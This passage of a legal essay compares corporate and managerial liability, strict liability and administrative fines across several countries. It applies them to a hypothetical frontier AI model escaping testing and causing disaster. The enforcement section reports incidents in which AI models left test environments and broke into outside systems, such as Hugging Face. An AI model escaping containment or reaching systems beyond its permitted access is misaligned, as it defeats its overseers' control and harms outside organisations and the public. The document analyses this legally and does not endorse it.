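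In 1975 the court applied the doctrine to John Park, the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rats in its Baltimore warehouse. Park said he had delegated sanitation to subordinates he trusted, but he already knew about similar problems at a warehouse in Philadelphia. The court upheld his conviction and a total fine of $250. It held such officers to "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance", but allowed a defence for an officer who was powerless to prevent the violation.

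Eggs sold by Quality Egg, an Iowa company, caused a salmonella outbreak in 2010 that may have sickened 56,000 people. Jack DeCoster owned the company, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Both pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour as responsible officers, although prosecutors did not claim that either had known the eggs were contaminated. The trial judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The company, which had also bribed an inspector, paid $6.79 million.

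A federal appeals court upheld the prison sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016) by two votes to one. The lead opinion reasoned that three months was relatively short and that the statute punished the DeCosters for their own failure to prevent the violation. The second judge in the majority thought the doctrine required negligence, which the trial judge had found, and the dissenting judge thought that nobody could go to prison without some guilty state of mind. Because two of the three judges wanted proof of personal fault, the case supports jailing negligent managers more strongly than it supports jailing careful ones.

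The food and drug statute punishes repeat offenders more severely, with up to three years in prison. In *United States v. Marschall* (2023), another federal appeals court upheld such a conviction and held that the seller of a misbranded drug need not have known it was misbranded.

A Mondaq article on autonomous AI agents suggests that legislatures could extend the responsible officer doctrine to the use of such agents. Park's defence would then become very important. A manager can make staff clean a warehouse, but may have no known way to ensure that a frontier model stays inside its test environment. A prosecutor would reply that the manager could have cancelled the test. If courts accepted that answer, the defence would rarely succeed.

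### State rulings against jail for an employee's crime

Several state courts have refused to jail business owners for what their employees did. John Koczwara owned a tavern in Pennsylvania where staff sold beer to minors without his knowledge. A court sentenced him to three months in jail and a $500 fine. In 1959 the state's supreme court upheld the fine but struck out the jail term as a violation of due process.

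Minnesota's supreme court went further in *State v. Guminga* (1986), where a waitress had served alcohol to a 17-year-old. It refused to let the restaurant's owner be convicted at all, because the offence carried a possible jail sentence and the criminal record could count against him later. The judges thought civil fines or the loss of a licence would protect the public well enough. In *Davis v. City of Peachtree City* (1983), Georgia's supreme court had similarly overturned the conviction of a convenience store chain's president for an employee's illegal sale of alcohol. According to Mondaq's account of the reasoning, due process protects people from losing their liberty and reputation over acts they did not commit, direct, assist or know about.

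Mondaq also cites a federal appeals court that in 1999 required "some form of personal blameworthiness" and held that a responsible relation to the wrongdoer was not enough. This is hard to reconcile with the language of the food and drug cases. The best reconciliation, offered in *DeCoster*, is that responsible officers are liable for their own omissions, while the tavern owner was held liable for the bartender's sale. But this distinction is substantive only if the officer could reasonably have done more.

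Most of these rulings protect human beings. In a 2000 case involving the supermarket chain Hy-Vee, an Iowa appeals court reasoned, according to Mondaq, that vicarious criminal liability violates due process unless the penalty is slight, the conviction carries no damaging stigma and the conduct was at least negligent. A conviction for an AI catastrophe would fail the first two conditions. But federal law has treated companies very differently for more than a century.

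### Canada's constitutional limit

Canada's 1978 pollution case placed offences with a due diligence defence between those requiring a guilty mind and those of absolute liability. Legislatures could still impose absolute liability if they used clear words. Section 7 of the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, adopted in 1982, limited that power by allowing the state to deprive people of liberty only in accordance with "the principles of fundamental justice".

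British Columbia had made it an offence to drive with a suspended licence, whether or not the driver knew of the suspension, and a first conviction meant at least seven days in jail. In the *BC Motor Vehicle Reference* (1985), the Supreme Court of Canada held that a law combining absolute liability with possible imprisonment violates section 7 of the Charter, even if the judge would impose only a fine.

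Justice Lamer allowed one exception, which a government might invoke after an AI disaster: violating section 7 for administrative convenience might be justifiable in exceptional conditions "such as natural disasters, the outbreak of war, epidemics, and the like". A law passed in calm times to deter careless testing would hardly qualify. Legislatures can also override section 7 for renewable five-year periods by expressly declaring it, which makes the Canadian rule easier to set aside than the German one.

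In *R. v. Wholesale Travel Group* (1991), prosecutors charged a travel company with misleading advertising for promoting holidays at "wholesale prices". The offence carried up to five years in prison. The Supreme Court of Canada held that negligence is enough fault for such an offence and, by five votes to four, that the statute could make the accused prove due diligence. Justice Cory argued that people who choose to enter a regulated field accept its standard of care, and that the state could rarely prove negligence when the company holds the relevant facts. Both arguments apply with some force to AI developers. However, the court struck down a rule that denied this defence to advertisers who had not promptly published a correction, because a careful person could fail to meet that condition.

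A company has no section 7 rights because it has no liberty to lose. Wholesale Travel could rely on section 7 only because the same offence applied to human beings, and Chief Justice Lamer indicated that the analysis would differ for an offence that applied only to companies. After wheels came off trucks and killed other road users, Ontario created an offence with fines of up to $50,000, no possibility of prison and no due diligence defence. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld the offence in 2003. Canada therefore accepts absolute liability for companies, at least where the fine is moderate, but forbids it where a person could go to jail.

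### Honest and reasonable mistake in Australia

Australia's leading case resembles the French prosecution of Amosi Salabiaku, except that the accused won his appeal. Customs officers at Melbourne airport found about 2.8 kilograms of heroin under the false bottom of He Kaw Teh's suitcase. In 1985 the High Court of Australia ordered a new trial, holding that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the heroin, largely because importing that quantity carried a possible life sentence.

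The judges also confirmed an intermediate category of offences, where the accused can rely on an honest and reasonable mistake. The accused must point to some evidence of a belief that would have made the act innocent if true, and the prosecutor must then disprove the mistake beyond reasonable doubt. This defence is more generous to the accused than the Canadian one on the burden of proof, but it is narrower because it protects only someone who held a definite and reasonable but false belief. It does not help a careful person who never considered the matter. In version A of the test case, the company could argue that it reasonably believed its test environment was sealed. If it knew that some risk of escape remained, the defence becomes doubtful, however good its precautions were.

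Australia has no national bill of rights, so its federal parliament can exclude the defence. The federal Criminal Code does this for offences it labels "absolute liability".

### How a person's crime becomes the company's

Under American law, a company is guilty of a crime if an employee commits it within the scope of the job and at least partly to benefit the company. This rule, which applies *respondeat superior* to crime, dates from *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). Managers at the railroad had paid illegal rebates to a sugar company, and a court fined the railroad $108,000. The railroad objected that the fine punished innocent shareholders. The Supreme Court replied that corporations now conducted most business, and that exempting them would remove the only effective means of control.

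Under American federal law, a company can be criminally liable for an employee's offence even if the employee is not senior and the company has good compliance measures. In 1972 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of Hilton Hotels for a purchasing agent's threat to boycott a supplier, although his superiors had told him not to take part in the boycott. American law softens this liability mainly through prosecutors' discretion and lower sentences. South Korea's Constitutional Court found this kind of liability unconstitutional in 2009.

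For a long time, English prosecutors who charged a company usually had to prove that its "directing mind and will" had committed the crime, which in practice meant a member of the board. In 1971 the House of Lords held that the manager of a Tesco supermarket was too junior to be its directing mind. The rule favoured large companies, whose directors seldom handle the details of individual transactions.

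Parliament replaced this approach in two steps. In December 2023 it made companies liable for economic crimes by their senior managers. Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* extended the rule to every criminal offence from 29 June 2026. If a senior manager commits an offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company commits it too. A senior manager is an "individual" who plays a significant role in running, or making decisions about, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities.

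The law firm Slaughter and May points out in *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) that the new rule has no defence of reasonable precautions and, unlike the American one, does not require an intention to benefit the company. A company could in theory be guilty of a fraud in which a manager stole from it. Prosecutors had brought no case under the narrower 2023 version by May 2026, so nobody knows how far down a company's hierarchy courts will count someone as a senior manager.

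### Failure-to-prevent offences

A failure-to-prevent offence makes a company guilty of not having stopped a crime, without attributing the crime itself to the company. Britain introduced the first such offence, for bribery, in 2010 and another, for helping people evade tax, in 2017. The most recent major example is section 199 of the *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023*, which covers fraud. Dechert's *The UK's New Failure to Prevent Fraud Offence* (2025) notes that it took effect on 1 September 2025.

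The accused must be a large organisation, meaning one that met at least two of three conditions in the previous financial year: turnover above £36 million, assets above £18 million and more than 250 employees. The prosecutor must show that a person "associated" with the organisation committed a listed fraud offence or helped someone else to commit one. Associated persons include employees, agents, subsidiaries and anyone else who performs services for the organisation or on its behalf.

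That person must also have intended to benefit, directly or indirectly, the organisation or a client they served on its behalf. The organisation is not liable for a fraud meant to benefit its client if the organisation was the intended victim. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any director knew of the fraud or was careless.

The organisation has a defence if it proves that its fraud prevention procedures were reasonable in all the circumstances, or that it was not reasonable to expect it to have any. The Home Office's *Guidance to organisations on the offence of failure to prevent fraud* describes suitable procedures but is only advisory. The penalty is a fine, and section 199 creates no liability for managers.

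This design is much closer to the culpability principle than *respondeat superior* is, because a company with good procedures should be acquitted. As with the Canadian defence, a careful company with poor records can still be convicted, but that is easier to accept when the only penalty is a fine on a large organisation.

### Why these rules falter with AI

All of these rules begin with a human offender. Under *respondeat superior*, a company's guilt normally "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to a 2009 federal decision that Mondaq quotes. An AI system is not an employee and has no intent that courts recognise. The English senior-manager rule applies only to individuals. Section 199 covers a "person" who commits fraud, and fraud requires dishonesty. An AI agent that deceived customers without any human's knowledge would therefore not trigger it, even if the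 agent's services were useful to the company.

Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, describes the result as conduct that is criminal in substance but beyond the law's reach. This is true of the attribution rules, but common law countries also have offences based on a company's own failures. Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to run their business, so far as is reasonably practicable, without exposing the public to health or safety risks. The duty applies whether the danger comes from a person, a boiler or a computer program. The employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more, and the fine has no upper limit.

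Britain's Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 covers organisations that cause a death through a gross breach of a duty of care. The prosecutor need not show that any individual is guilty, but must show that the way senior management organised the activity was a substantial part of the breach. Australia's federal code lets a court assess a company's negligence by adding together the conduct of any number of its employees. Canada's criminal code also lets courts combine several people's conduct, but requires a marked failure of care by the responsible senior officer, or by several senior officers together.

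### Treating the AI system's conduct as the company's

Mihailis Diamantis, an American law professor, would reform *respondeat superior* instead. According to Slabe's summary, Diamantis believes the premise that a company can act only through human beings is obsolete. Under his proposal, if a company controls an AI system and benefits from what it does, the law would treat the system's conduct as the company's own, much as if the system were an employee. Courts would infer the company's state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct.

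The main argument for this is equal treatment. A bank that replaces its traders with software should not escape liability for market manipulation that would be a crime if the traders did it. Otherwise companies would have a reason to automate whatever is legally risky.

Slabe makes three objections. Under *respondeat superior*, the quality of a company's safeguards is irrelevant, so a careful company would be as guilty as a careless one. A pattern of conduct may be difficult and expensive to establish, especially inside a complex AI system. Prosecutors would also still have to fit the system's behaviour into the definition of an existing crime. Slabe prefers a new failure-to-prevent offence for AI.

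The first objection is the most important for the culpability principle. It applies equally to the existing American rule for human employees, so Diamantis could fairly answer that the proposal only keeps the law consistent. But the existing rule at least requires a guilty human in the company. If a machine takes that person's place, a court could convict a company in which nobody did anything wrong.

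The proposal also fits a catastrophe less well than ordinary business crime. A trading program works for the bank's profit and under its control, and repeats its behaviour often enough to reveal a pattern. A model that escapes from a test may do so only once, brings the company no benefit, and is by then outside the company's control. Courts could hold that the company benefits from testing and controlled the model until it escaped, but that would stretch the meaning of both conditions.

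### The test case: fines and prison

In version A, where the company took every reasonable precaution, the main issue is whether a legislature could create a new absolute liability offence.

| Country | Fine on the careful company | Prison for a careful manager |
|---|---|---|
| England | Allowed if Parliament is explicit | Allowed if Parliament is explicit, but open to a human rights challenge |
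| United States | Probably allowed, unless grossly disproportionate | Unsettled, and doubtful for a long sentence |
| Canada | Allowed if the offence carries no prison term or covers only companies | Forbidden, unless an emergency justifies it or the legislature overrides the Charter |
| Australia | Allowed if parliament is explicit | Allowed if parliament is explicit |

The American entry for fines reflects the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. A judge might find a fine of billions of dollars grossly disproportionate for a blameless company, or might find it modest compared with thousands of deaths.

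In version B, the company's precautions were inadequate but no individual was to blame. Under existing law, the company would probably escape conviction under *respondeat superior*. In Britain it could face an unlimited fine under the 1974 Act, and a manslaughter conviction if senior management's organisation of the test contributed substantially to a gross breach. The Australian code allows a court to convict the company of a federal offence of negligence, if one covers the harm. The Canadian code probably does not allow a conviction, because no senior officer failed badly enough. A manager should not go to prison in any of these countries. The responsible officer doctrine could apply to managers in the United States if Congress extended it to AI, but *DeCoster* gives little support for jailing a manager who was not negligent.

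In version C, a manager overrode a written warning. An American company would be liable for the manager's crime even if the manager was junior, as long as the manager acted partly to benefit the company, for example by keeping a product launch on schedule. In Britain, section 250 would apply only if the manager was senior. Prosecutors would probably rely on the 2007 Act for the deaths, because it removed companies from the older offence of manslaughter by gross negligence.

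The manager's own liability depends on what the manager was warned about. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?* contrasts two American cases. Marjorie Knoller ignored repeated warnings about two large dogs, as well as about 30 incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people or other dogs. After the dogs killed a neighbour, a jury convicted her of second-degree murder, which in California requires awareness of endangering another person's life. But when Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide over a fatal fire in a Pinto, alleging that its executives had known of the defect and chosen to save money, the jury acquitted the company. If the manager was warned that the model could escape and shut down power grids, the case would be closer to Knoller's. If the warning mentioned only unspecified security problems, a jury might well acquit.

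## Administrative fines and the fault they require

If the culpability principle covered only what a statute calls a crime, a legislature could still penalize a careful company by having a regulator impose the penalty and calling it administrative. Germany already penalizes companies almost entirely through administrative fines. European courts don't rely on the statute's label when they decide which protections an accused company gets, but those protections don't always include a requirement of fault. American courts usually accept the label, and so allow large penalties on companies that were not at fault.

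### When an administrative fine counts as criminal

In *Engel and Others v. the Netherlands* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights considered when an offence counts as criminal even if national law labels it otherwise. Dutch soldiers had complained about punishments their commanders imposed under military discipline. The court's test, known as the Engel criteria, considers how national law classes the offence, what kind of offence it is, and how severe a penalty the accused risked. If national law classes the offence as criminal, the court does too. If it doesn't, either of the other two criteria can still make the offence criminal. The court treated the charges against three of the soldiers as criminal because they had risked months in a disciplinary unit. It did not treat Engel's as criminal, because his two days of strict arrest were too short.

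Whether a fine counts as criminal under the European Convention on Human Rights usually depends on the kind of offence. In 1978 a man named Öztürk drove into a parked car in Germany and was fined 60 marks. Germany had moved minor traffic offences out of its criminal law, and it charged him for the interpreter at his hearing, which the Convention forbids in criminal cases. The Strasbourg court held in 1984 that the offence was still criminal, despite the small fine, because the rule applied to all road users and the fine was meant to punish and deter.

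The EU Court of Justice has used the same criteria since 2012. Not every financial loss is a punishment under them. In the case of the German cheese exporter, the court regarded the penalty as part of a subsidy scheme that the exporter had chosen to join. An AI developer hasn't joined such a scheme, and a fine of several percent of its turnover is plainly meant to punish and deter. The fines in the EU's AI Act are therefore very probably criminal for the purposes of the Convention, whatever the EU calls them.

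### Weaker protection outside the core of criminal law

An administrative fine that counts as criminal may not bring the full protection of a criminal trial. In *Jussila v. Finland* (2006), the tax authorities had added a surcharge of about €309 to a man's value added tax because they found his bookkeeping deficient. The Finnish courts refused his request for an oral hearing, where he wanted to question the tax inspector. The European Court of Human Rights held that the surcharge was criminal but fell outside the "hard core of criminal law", where a conviction carries a significant stigma. The court said that fair trial guarantees need not apply with full strictness outside that core, and it found no violation.

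*Menarini Diagnostics v. Italy* (2011) applied this reasoning to a much larger sum. Italy's competition authority had fined a pharmaceutical company €6 million for colluding with competitors over diabetes tests. The authority had both investigated and punished the company, which would be unacceptable in an ordinary criminal case. The Strasbourg court allowed this because the company could appeal to judges with power to review the facts and the law and to change the fine.

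Both cases are about procedure, so they don't show that a state may drop the fault requirement. They also may not extend to the most serious AI harms. The argument for lighter guarantees depends on there being little stigma, and a regulator's finding that a company's breach led to thousands of deaths would carry as much stigma as most convictions.

*Janosevic v. Sweden* (2002) is the case that bears most directly on fault. A taxi operator received tax surcharges for understating his income. Swedish law set these at 20 or 40 percent of the unpaid tax and applied them almost automatically when a taxpayer supplied incorrect information. The tax office didn't have to show intent or negligence. The European Court of Human Rights held that the surcharges were criminal even though they required no fault. But it found them compatible with the presumption of innocence, because the authorities had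 to cancel a surcharge if the mistake was excusable or the result would be manifestly unreasonable. It did find violations over delay, since the tax office had demanded the money long before any court ruled.

This fits the reading of the Strasbourg cases that lets a state presume fault but not punish people who prove they had none. The excuse Swedish law allowed was narrow, and the court admitted that the presumption was hard to rebut. It accepted this partly because a tax system depends on people reporting their own income correctly, which they can usually do. A government could make a similar argument about AI companies, which know far more about their models than any regulator does. But predicting what a new model will do is much harder than reporting last year's income, so the excuse would have to be wider.

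### National rules that keep fault

Several countries require fault for administrative fines. Spain's Constitutional Court applied this requirement in judgment 76/1990, which reviewed a tax reform that made taxpayers punishable for "simple negligence". The court rejected the challengers' argument that parliament had quietly introduced strict liability, because negligence, however slight, is still a form of fault. The culpability principle continued to apply, so taxpayers who had been diligent could not be penalized merely for the result.

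Judgment 246/1991, which concerned a bank's duties to maintain security measures against crime, extended the principle to companies. The court said that a company has no will in the strict sense but can break the rules that bind it. It reasoned that a company can therefore deserve blame directly, because the rules have to protect people effectively and a company subject to them must bear the risk of breaking them. The argument from risk comes close to strict liability, since lawyers usually justify liability without fault in the same way. Spain's current statute on public administration is firmer on fault and allows administrative penalties only for intent or negligence.

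German and Italian law also require at least negligence for regulatory fines. Austria presumes negligence for many regulatory offences and lets the accused rebut the presumption, but since 2019 it no longer applies where the possible fine exceeds €50,000. This follows the idea in *Salabiaku* that presumptions must be more limited when more is at stake. A fine for an AI disaster would be far above €50,000, so the presumption would not apply.

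### The Deutsche Wohnen judgment

The most important European ruling on fault in company fines concerns Deutsche Wohnen, a Berlin property company that controls about 163,000 flats. In June 2017 the city's data protection authority found that companies in the group were storing tenants' documents in an electronic archive with no safeguards to ensure that those no longer needed were deleted. It asked the company to delete the documents by the end of the year, and the company replied that this was impossible for technical and legal reasons. In October 2019 the authority fined the company €14,385,000 under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law.

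A Berlin court threw out the fine because the authority had not attributed the breach to a manager, as section 30 of the German act on regulatory offences requires. The appeal court then asked the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) whether that requirement was compatible with the GDPR and whether authorities could fine a company merely because a breach had occurred.

In *Deutsche Wohnen SE v Staatsanwaltschaft Berlin* (2023), the CJEU rejected the German requirement that a regulator attribute a breach to an identified person before fining a company. A company answers for breaches by anyone who acts on its behalf in the course of its business. Member states may add procedural safeguards to the GDPR but no further conditions for a fine, because such conditions would weaken the deterrent effect of fines and make the law differ from country to country.

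The company won on the second question. The court held that the GDPR does not leave states free to fine companies without fault, rejecting the contrary argument of the German, Estonian and Norwegian governments and the Council of the EU. The GDPR lists "the intentional or negligent character of the infringement" among the factors for setting a fine, and none of the listed factors suggests that a company could be fined without fault. The judges added that the EU legislature had not thought such fines necessary for a high level of protection, and that companies in countries that allowed them would be at a competitive disadvantage.

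The court based this reasoning on the wording and purpose of one statute. It did not mention human dignity or the presumption of innocence, or say that a fine without fault would violate anyone's rights. If the EU adopted an AI law that expressly allowed fines without negligence, *Deutsche Wohnen* would not prevent this, and the Commission could cite the older judgments that accept strict liability for lorry owners and food retailers.

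### How little proves negligence

The court also borrowed two rules from competition law that make fault easy to prove. A regulator can fine a company that "could not be unaware" that its conduct was an infringement, whether or not it knew. The company's management also need not have taken part in the conduct or known about it, a rule the law firm Heuking stressed in *ECJ on Deutsche Wohnen SE case* (2023).

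*Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013), one of the competition cases the judges cited, shows how strict the first rule can be. Austrian freight companies had fixed prices after a law firm advised them that their arrangement was legal. The court held that the mistaken advice did not save them from a fine. An AI company that tested a dangerous model because its lawyers thought the AI Act didn't apply could be fined too, although it would have a better argument if the law was unclear when it ran the test.

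*ECJ Clarifies GDPR Administrative Fines* (Pingen, 2024) discusses the German case alongside a companion case from Lithuania, in which the court held that an organisation can be liable for data processing that a contractor carries out on its behalf, unless the contractor acted independently. The 1966 book club order was more favourable to companies.

It is unclear how a company can be negligent when no individual is. The judges may have meant that any employee's negligence counts as the company's. In that case, some individual must still be at fault, but the regulator need not name them. Or the judges may have meant that a company is negligent if, taken as a whole, it could have known better. Only this second reading covers version B of the test case, where no individual is to blame. It also better fits the court's phrase about what the company "could not be unaware" of, but no ruling has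 settled the question.

### The case back in Berlin

The dispute then returned to the German courts, and on 9 June 2026 the Berlin Regional Court cut the fine to €900,000. *Berlin Regional Court I Largely Overturns Multi-Million Euro GDPR Fine* (2026), by the company's lawyers at Latham & Watkins, called the decision an important precedent against strict liability. The regulator's press release, BlnBDI's *Landgericht Berlin bestätigt Verstoß der Deutsche Wohnen SE gegen die Datenschutz-Grundverordnung (DSGVO)* (2026), stressed that the court had confirmed the breach.

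Their accounts of the facts are compatible and together suggest what negligence meant here. According to Latham & Watkins, the company had started a project to replace the archive in 2016 and had spent over €4 million on it by May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply. No outsider accessed the data. But the judges thought the company could have finished sooner, and BlnBDI reports that they found better protection and timely deletion had been technically possible and reasonable to expect. Lauwereys (2026), in *Deutsche Wohnen data fine applauded by German regulator despite big reduction*, attributes the reduced fine to the company's cooperation and its work on a compliant system.

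A company that makes a real and expensive effort can therefore still be negligent if it is too slow, but the effort may save it more than nine tenths of the fine. This is some comfort to an AI developer whose care falls slightly short. The judgment is not final, as MLex's *Deutsche Wohnen's 2019 GDPR fine cut from €14.5m to €0.9m* (2026) notes, and either side can appeal.

In Germany, an authority can now fine a company under the GDPR without showing that a manager committed an offence, but it must still show this when it applies purely German rules. Since the Austrian bank ruling, money laundering fines also follow the GDPR approach.

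### Fines under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has two systems of fines. One applies to providers of general-purpose models, the kind in the test case. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission may fine such a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". Fault is therefore an explicit condition of these fines, whereas the court had to infer it from the GDPR.

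The infringement must be a breach of a duty in the Act. Providers of the most advanced models have the most demanding duties. According to the Commission statement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, they must address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control and cyberattacks. The Commission can also fine a provider that ignores a request for information, answers it misleadingly, or denies the Commission access to a model. None of these fines requires that anyone was hurt. The Commission would have to prove that the company was negligent about the safety duty, but not that it could have foreseen thousands of deaths, although the Commission may consider the gravity of the breach when it sets the amount.

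The procedure seems designed with *Menarini* in mind. The Commission both investigates companies and fines them, but before imposing a fine it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The ceiling is oddly low compared with the GDPR's, which is 4 percent of turnover for the most serious privacy breaches. A company can be fined a larger share of its turnover for keeping tenants' bank statements too long than for failing to contain a dangerous model.

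National authorities enforce the other system, which covers AI put to particular uses, such as recruitment. Under Article 99, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, the maximum fine is 7 percent of turnover or €35 million for prohibited practices and 3 percent or €15 million for most other breaches. Here intent or negligence is only one of ten factors that authorities consider. The others include the number of people affected, the company's size, what it gained, the precautions it took and whether it reported its own breach.

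A company could cite *Deutsche Wohnen* to argue that a law which lists negligence as a factor in fining implicitly requires it. The argument is weaker for Article 99 than it was for the GDPR. The court also relied on a GDPR provision on multiple breaches that mentions only intentional and negligent ones, and Article 99 has no such provision. More importantly, the GDPR leaves member states no discretion over the conditions for a fine, whereas Article 99 requires them to lay down the rules on penalties themselves. A member state might therefore be able to fine companies under Article 99 without proof of fault, if its own constitution allows it.

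### Restricting a model before it does harm

The Commission also has powers that require no fault because they are not punishments. Under *Article 93* (European Commission edition), it may request that a provider reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply can be fined. In July 2026 the Commission added procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which let it order urgent interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. It can do so based on a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act.

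Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, nevertheless told the news service MLex (2026) that the EU's AI Office, the Commission department in charge of these models, cannot restrict models from the European market and that fines are its strongest power. This is hard to reconcile with either text. He makes a better point when he says that a market restriction may achieve little if the model stays available online. A provider might also challenge the interim measures in court, because the Act authorised the Commission to adopt only "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards", and an order to keep a product off the market arguably goes beyond that.

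For the test case, the bigger problem is that these powers mostly concern the market. The model escapes before anyone offers it for sale, so an order not to release it would come too late. The Commission would need the power to stop the test. Its power to request measures against a systemic risk might cover this, but only after an evaluation and only if the Act applies to models in testing.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

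The Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By then OpenAI had disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic also reported that a model under test had got into the systems of three outside organisations. According to MLex, the Commission's first step was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies worldwide.

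Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient. The Office's requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October the European Commission convened a special meeting of the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models.

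Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Nobody has yet paid a fine under Article 101.

Whether the Act applies to the incidents may depend on its research exemption, which Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified as the central question. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Both companies were testing their models when the incidents happened, so some lawyers conclude that the Act doesn't apply.

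The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, but this exclusion is a poor fit for a model that escapes and attacks a real company. The Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The Commission instead told MLex that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has similarly argued that the Act can apply once a company deploys a model internally. This argument is plausible when staff use an unreleased model for their daily work, but much less so when a company runs a model only to find out whether it is dangerous.

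Officials could also look at the company's wider practice. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, thinks it would need updating if the exemption turned out to cover escaped models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, rejects a reading that creates a "regulatory black hole". Avoiding such a gap is a strong reason to change the law, but courts tend to read penal provisions narrowly, and a company is entitled to know in advance what conduct can lead to a fine of 3 percent of its turnover.

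A fine for the earliest incidents would also face the objection that it was retroactive. The safety duties had applied to new models since August 2025, but Article 101 took effect only on 2 August 2026, and the Charter forbids heavier penalties than those available at the time of an offence. The Commission would have an easier case over failings that continued after that date, or over misleading answers to its requests.

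### Civil penalties without fault in the United States

American regulators and prosecutors can seek civil penalties, which go to the government and often have the same purpose as criminal fines. The Supreme Court treats such a penalty as civil if the legislature meant it to be, unless there is "the clearest proof" that it is really criminal. In *United States v. Ward* (1980), the Coast Guard had imposed a $500 penalty on the operator of a drilling site in Oklahoma after oil escaped from a pit there. The court held that the penalty was civil, so the operator could not invoke the privilege against self-incrimination that applies in criminal cases.

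In *Hudson v. United States* (1997), prosecutors charged three Oklahoma bankers over transactions for which a banking regulator had already fined them and barred them from the industry. The Supreme Court allowed the prosecution because the earlier sanctions were civil. It classed them as civil partly because the regulator could impose them regardless of the bankers' state of mind. In *Janosevic*, by contrast, the Strasbourg court held that the absence of a fault requirement did not make the surcharge any less criminal. In American law, a legislature that leaves out fault strengthens its claim that the culpability principle does not apply.

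After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, a federal judge ordered Anadarko, which owned a quarter of the well but didn't operate it, to pay a civil penalty of $159.5 million. The judge accepted that Anadarko was not to blame for the spill. The Clean Water Act makes owners liable anyway, and fault affects only the size of the penalty. This is the closest precedent for punishing the blameless company in version A.

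Constitutional limits remain, but they concern procedure and the size of the fine. The ban on excessive fines covers civil penalties that are partly meant to punish. In 2024, the Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Jarkesy* that the federal securities regulator must bring fraud cases before a jury if it seeks civil penalties.

### State AI laws and the federal inquiry

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier AI developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The attorney general can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million per breach, depending on its severity. The statute does not generally require intent or negligence, but it protects a company that made a misleading statement in good faith if the statement was reasonable in the circumstances.

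New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Negotiations with the governor reduced the limits to $1 million and $3 million.

Neither law penalises a company for causing a disaster. Under SB 53, a developer that follows its published framework and reports on time owes no penalty, even if its model kills thousands of people. Liability without fault is much less troubling for breaching a framework than for causing a disaster, because a company writes its own framework and can usually tell whether it is complying. The objection that strict liability punishes people without fair warning therefore has little force here, though a company may respond by promising less in its framework.

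CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

The FTC is relying on its power over unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can deceive consumers in this sense without intending to, for example by overstating how securely it tests its models. But a first offence usually leads only to an order to stop. The FTC can seek penalties of a little over $50,000 per violation if the company later breaks that order, or if it knowingly broke a specific rule. Violations can add up. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 for breaking an earlier privacy order. This system gives a company a clear warning before punishment, which is sensible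 for misleading advertisements but of little use against a disaster that happens once.

### The test case: $500 billion in losses

Suppose that the company in the test case has a worldwide turnover of $50 billion. The most it could pay would be as follows.

| Law | Must the authority prove fault? | Maximum | Share of the $500 billion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 | Yes | $1.5 billion | 0.3% |
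| California's SB 53 | Not generally | $1 million per violation | 0.0002% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Not generally | $3 million per repeat violation | 0.0006% |

A fine of 3 percent would match the loss only if the company's turnover were nearly $17 trillion. Capped fines therefore can't make the company bear the full cost of the disaster. Whether they can still deter is a question for economic models.

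In version A, the Commission could not impose a fine under Article 101 because nobody was negligent. California could penalise the company only for departing from its own framework or failing to report properly, but it could do so even if the lapse was nobody's fault.

Administrative fines reach furthest beyond German criminal and regulatory law in Version B. If the research exemption does not apply, the Commission need not find a guilty manager. It would argue that the company as a whole could not have been unaware that nobody had checked how the teams' work fitted together. The EU court would probably accept this argument, although it has not yet had to say what makes an organisation negligent.

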